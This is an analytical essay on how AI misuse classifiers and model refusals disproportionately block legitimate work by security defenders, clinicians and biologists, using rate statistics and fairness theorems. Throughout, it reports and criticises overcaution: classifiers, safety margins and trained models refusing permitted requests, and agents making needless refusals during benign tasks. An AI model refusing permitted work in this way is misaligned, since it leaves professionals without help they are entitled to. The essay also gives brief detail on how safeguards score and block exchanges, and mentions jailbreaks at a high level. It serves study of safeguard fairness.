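# Measuring how wrongly blocked AI requests fall on particular professional groups

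## How misuse classifiers come to block legitimate professional work

Companies that offer large AI models to the public also run misuse classifiers, which are automated systems meant to catch requests that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A classifier scores a request, or the model's answer, for possible misuse and triggers a block when the score passes a set level. Most users rarely run into these blocks, but people who study attacks, poisons or pathogens for a living can run into them often, because their legitimate questions resemble the ones the classifiers are meant to stop.

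Suppose a security analyst finds malicious software on a hospital server that comes back after every restart, and asks an AI model, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism is the means by which malware keeps itself running. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) use this question as an example in *Defensive Refusal Bias* and note that an attacker would ask it in the same words. The text doesn't show whether the person asking wants to remove the mechanism or copy it.

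### From a score to a block

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the workings of its classifiers in some detail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It begins with a probe, a light calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it reads and writes. The probe turns those numbers into a score for how harmful the exchange looks, and since the model has computed them anyway, running it on all traffic costs next to nothing. The score is a moving average over successive tokens (the word fragments in which a model works), so one alarming word does not normally set it off. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system then combines the two results:

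final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, screens cybersecurity requests in the same two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

How much legitimate work a classifier blocks depends heavily on its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This makes different classifiers comparable and fixes the refusal rate for the average user, but the rate for a chemist or a malware analyst could still be almost anything. Their results hint at this, since at the same 0.1% setting the probe flagged benign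 scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

OpenAI instead screens requests by topic first. Cunningham and colleagues note that its first tier is a fast filter that sends anything related to biology to a more compute-intensive check. This design sends all of a virologist's work requests to the second check but almost none of a tax lawyer's.

Some blocked requests still get an answer. In Anthropic's apps, most flagged requests to Fable 5 fall back to a less capable Claude Opus model, and the app notifies the user. The API, which other companies use to build their products, returns a refusal with a code for the policy area by default, unless the customer turns on fallback. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that anyone can download and that returns a verdict, a category and a confidence score. An application can use these to block a clear case of cyber abuse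 and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the check also covers files, web search results and stored memory, so an incident report the analyst attaches may trigger a block when the typed question alone would not. A block can also come well into a conversation. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build working attacks on known software flaws, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. An honest user could lose the stronger model as far into a job.

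A fallback also affects later turns in the conversation. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. In the API, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later turns can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour without a new refusal. A count of refusals will therefore miss some of the answers from the weaker model.

A classifier block differs from a refusal by the model itself. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and such a refusal is an answer the model writes, which does not trigger Anthropic's automatic fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn customers that both events can reach them as a "refusal", with a category field to identify the classifier's blocks. Over-refusal covers any declining, blocking or downgrading of a legitimate request, whichever system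 does it. The difference may not matter to the analyst, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because moving a classifier's threshold will not change what the model has learned to decline.

### Counting the outcomes

A request is either misuse or legitimate, and the classifier either blocks it or lets it through. Imagine 1,000 requests from people who work in microbiology laboratories, with invented numbers, counting a fallback as a block:

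| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 591 | 399 | 990 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group's requests that are truly misuse, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, here 60%. Recall is the share of truly harmful requests that it flags, here 9 out of 10. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly misuse, here 9 out of 600, or 1.5%. When misuse is rare, a classifier can easily have high recall and very low precision, because the few harmful requests it catches are far outnumbered by the legitimate ones it flags.

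The false-positive rate is the share of requests the classifier should allow that it blocks instead. If the developer meant to allow every legitimate request, the rate would be 591 out of 990, about 60%. Developers of the most capable models intend to block some legitimate requests, and the rate changes a great deal when it is calculated only over requests their policy allows.

Published accounts do not always distinguish the share of all queries blocked from the share of harmless queries blocked. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for general readers, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". But a flag rate also counts the misuse that the classifier caught. Where nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is in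 effect an upper limit on the share of harmless queries blocked, so the summary's wording does not understate that share. The two rates can differ widely in a group with a high base rate of misuse.

### The safety margin and the four tiers

Some blocks on harmless requests are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block requests it knows are likely benign, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. The margin raises recall, because a harmful request that scores slightly too low is still blocked. It also limits jailbreaks, which are unusual wordings that get round safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.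 It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could release the model's other abilities widely.

Developers can also change what a classifier blocks after a model launches. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. In the company's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the new classifier burdens ordinary programmers while doing very little to hinder attackers.

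In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts tasks into four tiers, and the middle two are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

| Tier | Examples of professional tasks | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Getting past antivirus software; debugging malware | Block all |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission); writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
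| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Analysing logs; reverse-engineering malware to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as defence evasion, but blocks them anyway because they help attackers much more. For the high-risk tier, it writes that whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation has little reliable evidence of either.

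The analyst's work is awkward to sort because a single afternoon of it can fall into three tiers. Reverse-engineering malware is benign on this list, but the analyst's question about persistence is high-risk dual-use. If the analyst then asks for a change to the malicious code so that it can be observed running safely, the request looks like modifying malware, which is prohibited.

### Blocked by mistake or blocked by policy

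A false positive is a block on a request that the developer meant its policy to allow. If a biologist asks Fable 5 a textbook question about cell division and the request falls back to a weaker model, that is a false positive. If the request is about designing a virus for gene therapy, the fallback is an intended block of legitimate work, because it follows the developer's policy even though the biologist's purpose is legitimate. The biologist may see the same notice in both cases.

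A refusal alone does not show which of these has happened, or even whether anything judged the request dangerous. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for genetic designs, treats refusal as a policy response that is correlated with hazard but is not a finding of it. In its test, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones.

The distinction can greatly change a published rate. Suppose the policy in the microbiologist example is to block 600 of the 990 legitimate requests and allow the other 390. The classifier blocks 570 of the 600 and 21 of the 390. The false-positive rate is now 21 out of 390, or 5.4%. The block rate on legitimate work, which is the share of a group's legitimate requests that the classifier stops by error or by policy, is still 591 out of 990, or about 60%. A developer could lower the false-positive rate by widening the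 policy, since blocks that used to be errors would then be intended.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) defines false positives as blocks on content outside the classifier's scope, which still includes much of virology, toxicology and molecular design. But the same post also uses the term for blocks on legitimate users when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The term is just as easy to use loosely for safety-margin blocks. A block on a task that the policy lists as benign is still a false positive, even though the developer expected and accepted some such blocks.

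The narrow definition of a false positive can affect which professionals pay for refusals. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges API customers for biology refusals that arrive before any output but not for equivalent cyber refusals, so a virologist can be charged where a penetration tester would not be. Anthropic's stated reason is that it measures few false positives in biology. Yet its help page for the same models advises against using them for professional biology research and drug development. The two statements are compatible because much professional biology falls within the scope of the block, so refusing it does not count as a false positive under the narrow definition.

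### Defenders, clinicians and life scientists

Most of these blocks fall on three groups, for somewhat different reasons. Security defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers because they work on attacks. Campbell and colleagues argue that defenders must use offensive terms such as "exploit" and "payload" to understand and counter an attack. Some of the resulting blocks are errors, as when a classifier blocks someone reading logs. Others are policy, as with penetration testing, unless the tester qualifies for looser safeguards through a verification programme.

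Clinicians ask about overdoses, toxins and infections, which a poisoner might also ask about. Their trouble with Fable 5 arose largely because their work is close to a field that Anthropic wanted to restrict. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests related to biology and chemistry to a weaker model, including everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks as a result.

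In the life sciences, legitimate work often overlaps with misuse in substance as well as wording, and rewording a request can't remove that overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives the newer example of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Skill at predicting how a genetic change affects the virus's shell helps researchers develop these therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

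Classifiers seem to block harmless questions more often when the questions are more advanced. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of Anthropic's system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a school- and college-level test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. Better classifiers may therefore help chemists who are blocked by mistake, but they won't help virologists whose work the policy restricts, because a more accurate classifier would block that work more reliably.

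## How a low average rate can hide a high rate for a small group

A developer's overall block rate is an average of the rates for different groups of users, weighted by the traffic each group sends. A profession that sends very little traffic barely moves the average, however often the classifier blocks its members. Testers of other AI systems have run into the same problem. According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), the US standards agency NIST reported overall error rates for commercial face-recognition systems for decades before it broke them down by race, sex, age and country of birth in 2019.

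### The weighted average and its ceiling

Let w be a group's share of legitimate traffic and r its block rate on legitimate work. The overall rate R is the sum, over all groups, of share times rate:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

None of these terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any one group, w × r is therefore at most R, and dividing by w gives a ceiling on the group's rate:

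r ≤ R ÷ w (and never more than 100%)

For a given average, a group's block rate is highest when all the platform's blocks fall on that group. If the average is 5% and the group sends 5% of the traffic, the developer could block 100% of the group's requests, block nobody else, and still truthfully report an average of 5%.

An average block rate limits a group's rate only if the average is smaller than the group's share of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a block rate of 0.05% of queries for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the classifier could have blocked at most 5% of the queries from a profession that sends 1% of all queries, but it could have blocked every query from a profession that sends 0.05%.

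The same inequality limits how much of the traffic could face a known high rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai and blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. Dividing 0.38 by 26 gives about 1.5%, so questions blocked at that higher rate could have made up at most about 1.5% of the traffic. On 1,000 chemistry-related queries from real users, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The additional 3.4% is about nine times the increase on general traffic, though the comparison is rough because the two samples came from different platforms.

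The way the researchers set their thresholds probably contributes to this pattern. They limited false positives only on general collections of prompts, as with the later system's 0.1% setting. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks, which tends to concentrate the allowed false positives among requests that look most like misuse.

A more general version of the ceiling covers losses that vary from one request to the next. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) states that if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the worst-off group's average loss cannot exceed the average over the share α of examples with the largest losses. If a block counts as 1 and an answer as 0, this limit is again R ÷ α, capped at 100%. A developer can calculate it without knowing anyone's profession, but the result may be far too pessimistic. *Fairness Without Demographics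 in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), which uses a related bound to train models, finds that bound loosest when the minimum group size is small and the largest losses fall on a few members of a group that otherwise does well.

### An invented platform

In this invented example, a platform handles 100,000 legitimate sessions, and a session counts as blocked if the classifier blocks anything in it. The developer then releases an update that helps clinicians and ordinary users.

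| Group | Sessions | Block rate | Blocked sessions | Block rate after update | Blocked sessions after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% | 900 |
| Defenders | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 40% | 800 |
| Clinicians | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 2% | 60 |
| Everyone else | 94,000 | 1% | 940 | 0.1% | 94 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.2% | 3,240 | 1.9% | 1,854 |

Before the update, the average block rate is 3.2%, but no group has that rate. The three professions account for 6% of sessions and 71% of blocks. The average is more than three times the rate for everyone else and less than a twenty-fifth of the rate for biologists.

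The update cuts blocked sessions by 43%. The developer could fairly call this a large improvement, and clinicians would agree. But biologists are blocked as often as before, so their share of all blocks rises from 28% to 49%.

A team judged on the average has little reason to prefer a different update. Cutting everyone else's rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 846 blocked sessions. Ending all blocks on biologists would remove 900, but would probably be much harder because their requests are more like the ones the classifier is meant to stop. The two changes would lower the average by nearly the same amount, although the first saves an ordinary user about one session in a hundred and the second gives biologists a usable product.

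### Requests, sessions and users

The rate also depends on what the developer counts. If each request has a chance p of a block, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one block in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request independently has a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of 50 requests is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so a rate that looks tolerable for one question affects most sessions of that length.

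The invented platform looks much better if blocks are counted per request instead of per session. Suppose every session contains 50 independent requests. By the same formula, a biologist who has 90% of sessions blocked has only 4.5% of requests blocked, and the platform's average falls from 3.2% of sessions to about 0.1% of requests, even though the classifier is the same. This difference in units alone means that the Sonnet 4.5 figure of 0.05% of queries is not comparable with Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, which was fewer than 5% of sessions.

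Counting affected users gives yet another result. If everyone on the invented platform has 20 independent sessions a month, about 18% of ordinary users are blocked at least once, as are 99% of clinicians and practically all biologists. Clinicians and biologists look almost equally affected by this count, but the typical clinician has four sessions blocked and the typical biologist has eighteen.

The same thing happens in medical screening. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, a study of mammography, reports a 4.1% chance of a false positive on a first visit and a 1.4% to 2.2% chance on each later one. Over ten visits, the cumulative chance is 18.2% overall, but 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for women without one. The overall figure is therefore close to the risk for most women but far below the risk for those with a history.

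### Why blocks cluster

Blocks are unlikely to be independent. People tend to ask about the same things all day, so a toxicologist whose first question triggers a block will probably trigger another. If the average chance of a block is 2% per request and each session has 50 requests, the share of sessions with at least one block could be anywhere from 2%, if the classifier blocks every request in a few sessions and none in the rest, to 100%, if each session gets exactly one block. Independent blocks would give 64%. Clustering lowers that share but raises the average number of blocks per affected session. For example, if all the blocks fall in a tenth of sessions, each of those sessions has about ten blocked requests.

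Research on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, faces a similar problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be roughly constant for each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would need. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that pooled results cannot establish whether the risk falls within each task. Even if it were constant, agents would tend to fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones, so the risk would appear to fall in the pooled results. Zhao also cites evidence that failures cluster by task. When the evaluator METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all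 failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

This evidence concerns failed tasks, but the same reasoning applies to blocks. Sessions that reach their fortieth request without a block will mostly be about harmless subjects. A developer's logs may therefore show the risk falling as sessions get longer, even if a biologist's fortieth request is as likely to trigger a block as the first.

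A flag can also affect more than the content that triggered it. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe check an answer as the model writes it, and a single flag cuts off the rest. OpenAI's coding tool Codex sends suspicious cyber requests to a weaker model, which OpenAI predicts on its *Cyber Safety* page will affect "a very small portion of traffic". According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on an individual developer's blog, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user is verified or the restriction lifts. If so, that small portion could include every request from some security professionals.

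Long agent tasks are the most exposed to wrongful blocks because they involve many requests and a lot of outside material for the classifier to check, and a block near the end can waste all the earlier work. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) allows for this by counting a whole benign task as a false positive if the agent makes even one needless refusal. By that count, MAGE, one of the defences tested, wrongly refused during 5 of 50 tasks. All five involved databases or a command-line terminal, and none involved ordinary files or the note-taking app Notion.

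Retrying a refused request may not help. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, ran 97 benign agent tasks on small open models, with and without training against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. One such defence, SecAlign, made the models refuse at the first step on almost half the tasks. The agent software treated each refusal as an error and retried, often getting more refusals until it ran out of steps. The share of tasks that ended this way rose from 13% to 36% on one model and from 50% to 99% on another.

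Those figures are probably higher than a user of a leading model would see. The refusals came from the models' training, and the researchers had each model always pick its most likely next word, which raises the chance of a repeated refusal. Meta's version of SecAlign, on a slightly newer model, left the share at 14%. If a system falls back to a weaker model, the agent can also continue, although the user may not get the quality they paid for.

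### Measuring concentration

There are several ways to measure how unevenly blocks fall, and an update can look helpful by one measure but not by another. The table shows four of these measures for the invented platform.

| Measure | Definition | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of group rates | Biologists' block rate divided by everyone else's | 90 | 900 |
| Share of blocks | Biologists' blocks divided by all blocks | 28% | 49% |
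| Worst-group rate | Highest block rate of any group | 90% | 90% |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality of blocks across users, from 0 (all equal) towards 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The ratio of group rates is easy to explain but ignores the level of both rates. Rates of 0.9% and 0.01% also give a ratio of 90, though both groups are rarely blocked. In the example, the ratio grows tenfold because everyone else's rate falls, while nothing changes for biologists. A developer could shrink the ratio by blocking ordinary users more. The ratio also depends on whether it compares blocked or unblocked sessions. Before the update, everyone else gets an unblocked session about ten times as often as biologists do, and the update hardly changes that. A high ratio also doesn't show that the classifier treats the same question differently for different people. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated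 evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that gaps between groups can come from differences in their data, which here would mean differences in what they ask.

A group's share of all blocks shows how much of the total burden it bears, but this share depends on the group's size. Before the update, everyone else bears 29% of the blocks, slightly more than biologists, because everyone else is such a large group. Dividing a group's share of blocks by its share of traffic corrects for size. For biologists this gives 28, which is also their block rate divided by the average rate. Like the ratio, this number rises when other people are wrongly blocked less often.

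The worst-group rate stays at 90%, which is accurate for biologists. But it does not reflect the 1,386 sessions that the update unblocked or the number of people in the worst group. It also depends on how the groups are defined. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Without a minimum size, the worst group could be a single user with a rate of 100%. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one data point produces the largest possible gap until the researchers weight the gap by group size.

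Weighting by size, however, can hide a high rate in a small group. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the data by the gap between its false-positive rate and the overall rate, and they require the product to stay below a chosen tolerance. They accept that this can leave out small groups, because small samples give unreliable rates. If every block in the invented example counts as a false positive, biologists score 1% × 87 points, or 0.87 points. With a tolerance of one point, a classifier that blocks nine in ten of their sessions would pass. The three professions combined score 2.1 points and would fail, so the result depends on whether someone tests them as one group.

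*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) treats such choices as different ways of weighting groups by size. Some measures give full weight to every group on a fixed list, while others scale the weight with size or ignore groups below a minimum size. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) offers a compromise, which is to average the gap over the worst-off groups up to a set share of the population. On the invented platform, the worst-off 3% of sessions belong to biologists and defenders, and their average gap is 53 points. This average still indicates a serious problem and does not depend entirely on the smallest group.

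Small samples make all the group measures imprecise. MAGE's three failures in ten database tasks give a rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. A random sample of 5,000 sessions from the invented platform would contain only about 50 from biologists. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts often leave out very small groups or merge them into an "other" category. If an analyst merged the biologists with everyone else, the combined block rate would be 1.9%, which would hide the biologists' higher rate.

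An analyst can draw a Lorenz curve without knowing users' professions. The analyst orders users from least to most blocked and plots the cumulative share of blocks against the cumulative share of users. If everyone had the same number of blocks, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further the curve falls below that line, the more concentrated the blocks are. The Gini coefficient is one minus twice the area under the curve. The values in the table assume that all users have the same number of sessions and exactly their group's block rate. Very different curves can have the same coefficient (*Energy Justice and Equity*, 2023), so the curve is more informative.

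A Lorenz curve also does not show the overall level of blocking. If the developer blocked 90% of each person's sessions, the Gini coefficient would be zero. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) discusses the generalised Lorenz curve, which does show the level because it plots cumulative amounts instead of cumulative shares. On the invented platform, the generalised curve is lower after the update, which correctly shows fewer blocks, but the last section of the curve, which represents biologists, rises by exactly as much as before.

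When blocks are rare, chance alone can make them look concentrated. If every user had one session and the same 3.2% risk, about 3% of users would receive all the blocks and the Gini coefficient would be 0.97, higher than in either version of the invented platform. Before concluding that some users face a higher risk than others, an analyst would need to follow users over many sessions or compare the curve with what chance would produce. Even then, the analyst could not tell from the curve whether the most-blocked users were biologists or attackers.

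## What fairness theorems say about unequal error rates, and whether unequal rates are unfair

Two theorems from a debate over criminal justice show that an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy certain kinds of equality at the same time when groups have different base rates. The theorems also apply to misuse classifiers. A developer that blocks biologists far more often than other users might therefore argue that it cannot treat every group alike, but the theorems justify only some of the gaps it might find.

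### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of rearrest. Judges in parts of the United States use the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the main results. Among defendants the police did not rearrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. Among those the police did rearrest, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

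Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. The same data support this, since they imply that the police rearrested about 63% of the Black defendants rated high risk and about 59% of the white ones. In the terms used for misuse classifiers, Northpointe compared precision, while ProPublica compared false-positive rates and recall.

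ProPublica's standard corresponds to equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier meets this criterion if its predictions are statistically independent of group among people with the same true answer. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means equal recall and equal false-positive rates in every group. They also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a misuse classifier, those are the people with legitimate requests, so equal opportunity requires equal false-positive rates. Hardt and colleagues reject the simpler demand for equal flag rates because even a perfect classifier would flag a larger share of requests from a group with a higher rate of misuse.

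*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) separately showed why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers. The second paper sets three conditions for scores that state a probability. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3 should turn out to be true cases. The second is that true cases should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for harmless cases.

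A short calculation shows the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its harmless cases and y the average score of its true cases. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group must equal the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranging gives x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the system predicts every case correctly and with certainty. The three conditions can therefore hold together only with perfect prediction or equal base rates.

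Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which base rates count as nearly equal if the absolute difference between them is small. When misuse is rare in every group, base rates are always this close, so the approximate version rules out very little. Chouldechova's result is more useful here because it concerns ratios, and one group's base rate can be ten times another's even when both are tiny.

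### Deriving Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a developer's policy allows every legitimate request, so the false-positive rate equals the block rate on legitimate work. One group sends N requests, with base rate p.

The group sends pN misuse requests, and the classifier flags recall × pN of them. Precision then fixes how many legitimate requests it flags along the way. At a precision of 2%, for example, 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, which is 49 wrong flags for each correct one. In general there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong flags per correct flag. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags gives the number of legitimate requests blocked, and dividing by the (1 − p)N legitimate requests gives

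false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows this for a million requests from each of two invented groups, with recall at 95% and precision at 2% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misuse requests | 1,000 | 100 |
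| Misuse flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 46,550 | 4,655 |
| False-positive rate | 4.7% | 0.47% |

Group A's legitimate users are blocked ten times as often as group B's, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the classifier catches the same share of misuse. The developer could equalise the false-positive rates, but precision or recall would have to change in at least one group. If precision stays at 2%, lowering group A's false-positive rate to 0.47% means catching only about 95 of its 1,000 misuse requests. Raising group B's rate to 4.7% instead would satisfy equalized odds, but it would block ten times as many harmless requests in that group without catching any more misuse. The attractive option is to keep group A's recall at 95% and raise its precision to about 17%, but that requires a better classifier.

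The two exceptions also follow from the identity. If base rates are equal, all three measures can be equal across groups. If prediction is perfect, every group has 100% precision, 100% recall and a false-positive rate of zero.

### Gaps that base rates do not explain

Suppose two groups have the same base rate of misuse, 1 in 10,000, and the same recall, 95%, but the classifier blocks 30% of the first group's legitimate requests and 1% of the second's. In a million requests from the first group, it blocks 95 misuse requests and about 300,000 legitimate ones, so about 1 in 3,200 blocked requests is misuse. In a million from the second group, it also blocks 95 misuse requests but only about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 1 in 106 is misuse.

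The first group has a much higher false-positive rate and much lower precision than the second. Chouldechova's theorem can't justify this gap, because equal precision and equal error rates conflict only when base rates differ, and here the base rates are the same. A better classifier could bring the first group level with the second on both measures.

The gap arises because the classifier separates the first group's harmless requests from misuse less well. To catch 95% of misuse, the developer has to set the threshold below 95% of the misuse scores. Very few of the second group's harmless requests score above that threshold, but nearly a third of the first group's do. This problem can look small when separation is measured by AUC, the probability that a random misuse request scores higher than a random harmless one. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these block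 rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.94 in the first group and 0.998 in the second, and a developer could call both figures excellent.

The identity also gives a rough test for any claim that base rates explain a gap in false-positive rates. If precision and recall are the same in two groups, the ratio of their false-positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of misuse. Base rates alone could explain false-positive rates of 30% and 1% only if misuse were about thirty times as common in the first group. On the invented platform whose classifier blocks 90% of biologists' sessions and 1% of everyone else's, misuse would have to be about ninety times as common in biologists' sessions as in other sessions.

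Differences in base rates cannot fully explain the result of Anthropic's early test on chemistry questions, where the classifiers blocked graduate-level questions far more often than easier ones. All of these were exam questions, so neither set contained any misuse. Advanced questions in real traffic may more often be misuse, and the classifiers may in effect have learned this, but the test can't show that.

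### Unknown base rates

The base rates of misuse among biologists, clinicians and security defenders are unknown, and could be higher or lower than the general public's. A malware analyst is probably less likely to misuse an answer about malware than a stranger who asks the same question. But a serious attacker needs expert help and can easily claim to be a defender. The base rate may therefore depend on how the developer defines the group. It could be higher than the general public's if the group includes everyone who asks about malware, and lower if it includes only people with checked credentials.

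A developer's own records may not settle this. If staff look for misuse mainly among flagged requests, they will find more of it in the groups the classifier flags most. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) discusses the same problem with arrest records, which reflect police behaviour as well as crime. One of its examples is a 1976 US Supreme Court case in which Oklahoma used drunk-driving statistics to defend letting women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home.

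The choice of what to count as a true case can also make a classifier look better. In the earlier example of 1,000 microbiology requests, precision was 1.5%, but the developer's policy restricted 570 of the 591 legitimate requests that the classifier blocked. Counting everything the policy restricts as a true case raises precision to 96.5% and the base rate from 1% to 61%. The high block rate on microbiologists then looks like the natural result of a high base rate, although the classifier has blocked the same requests. Long makes a related criticism of COMPAS, which measures the risk of rearrest when judges want to know the risk of a new crime.

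### Is an unequal false-positive rate unfair in itself?

Long, a philosopher, argues that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair, and uses an example about grading. A course has two sections of 30 students each. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, one in five of the Bs the teacher gives should have been an A. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, and 2 are wrong, so 10% of the 20 students who deserved an A miss out. The teacher gives 20 Bs in Section 2, and 4 are wrong, so 40% of the 10 students who deserved an A miss out.

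Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded him by the same standard there, and a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. More generally, Long argues that people can't complain that a higher false-positive rate is unfair to their group if it gives none of them a reason to prefer another group. Long adds that equalising the rates would mean raising grades in Section 2 or lowering them in Section 1 just because of how other students wrote, which seems plainly wrong.

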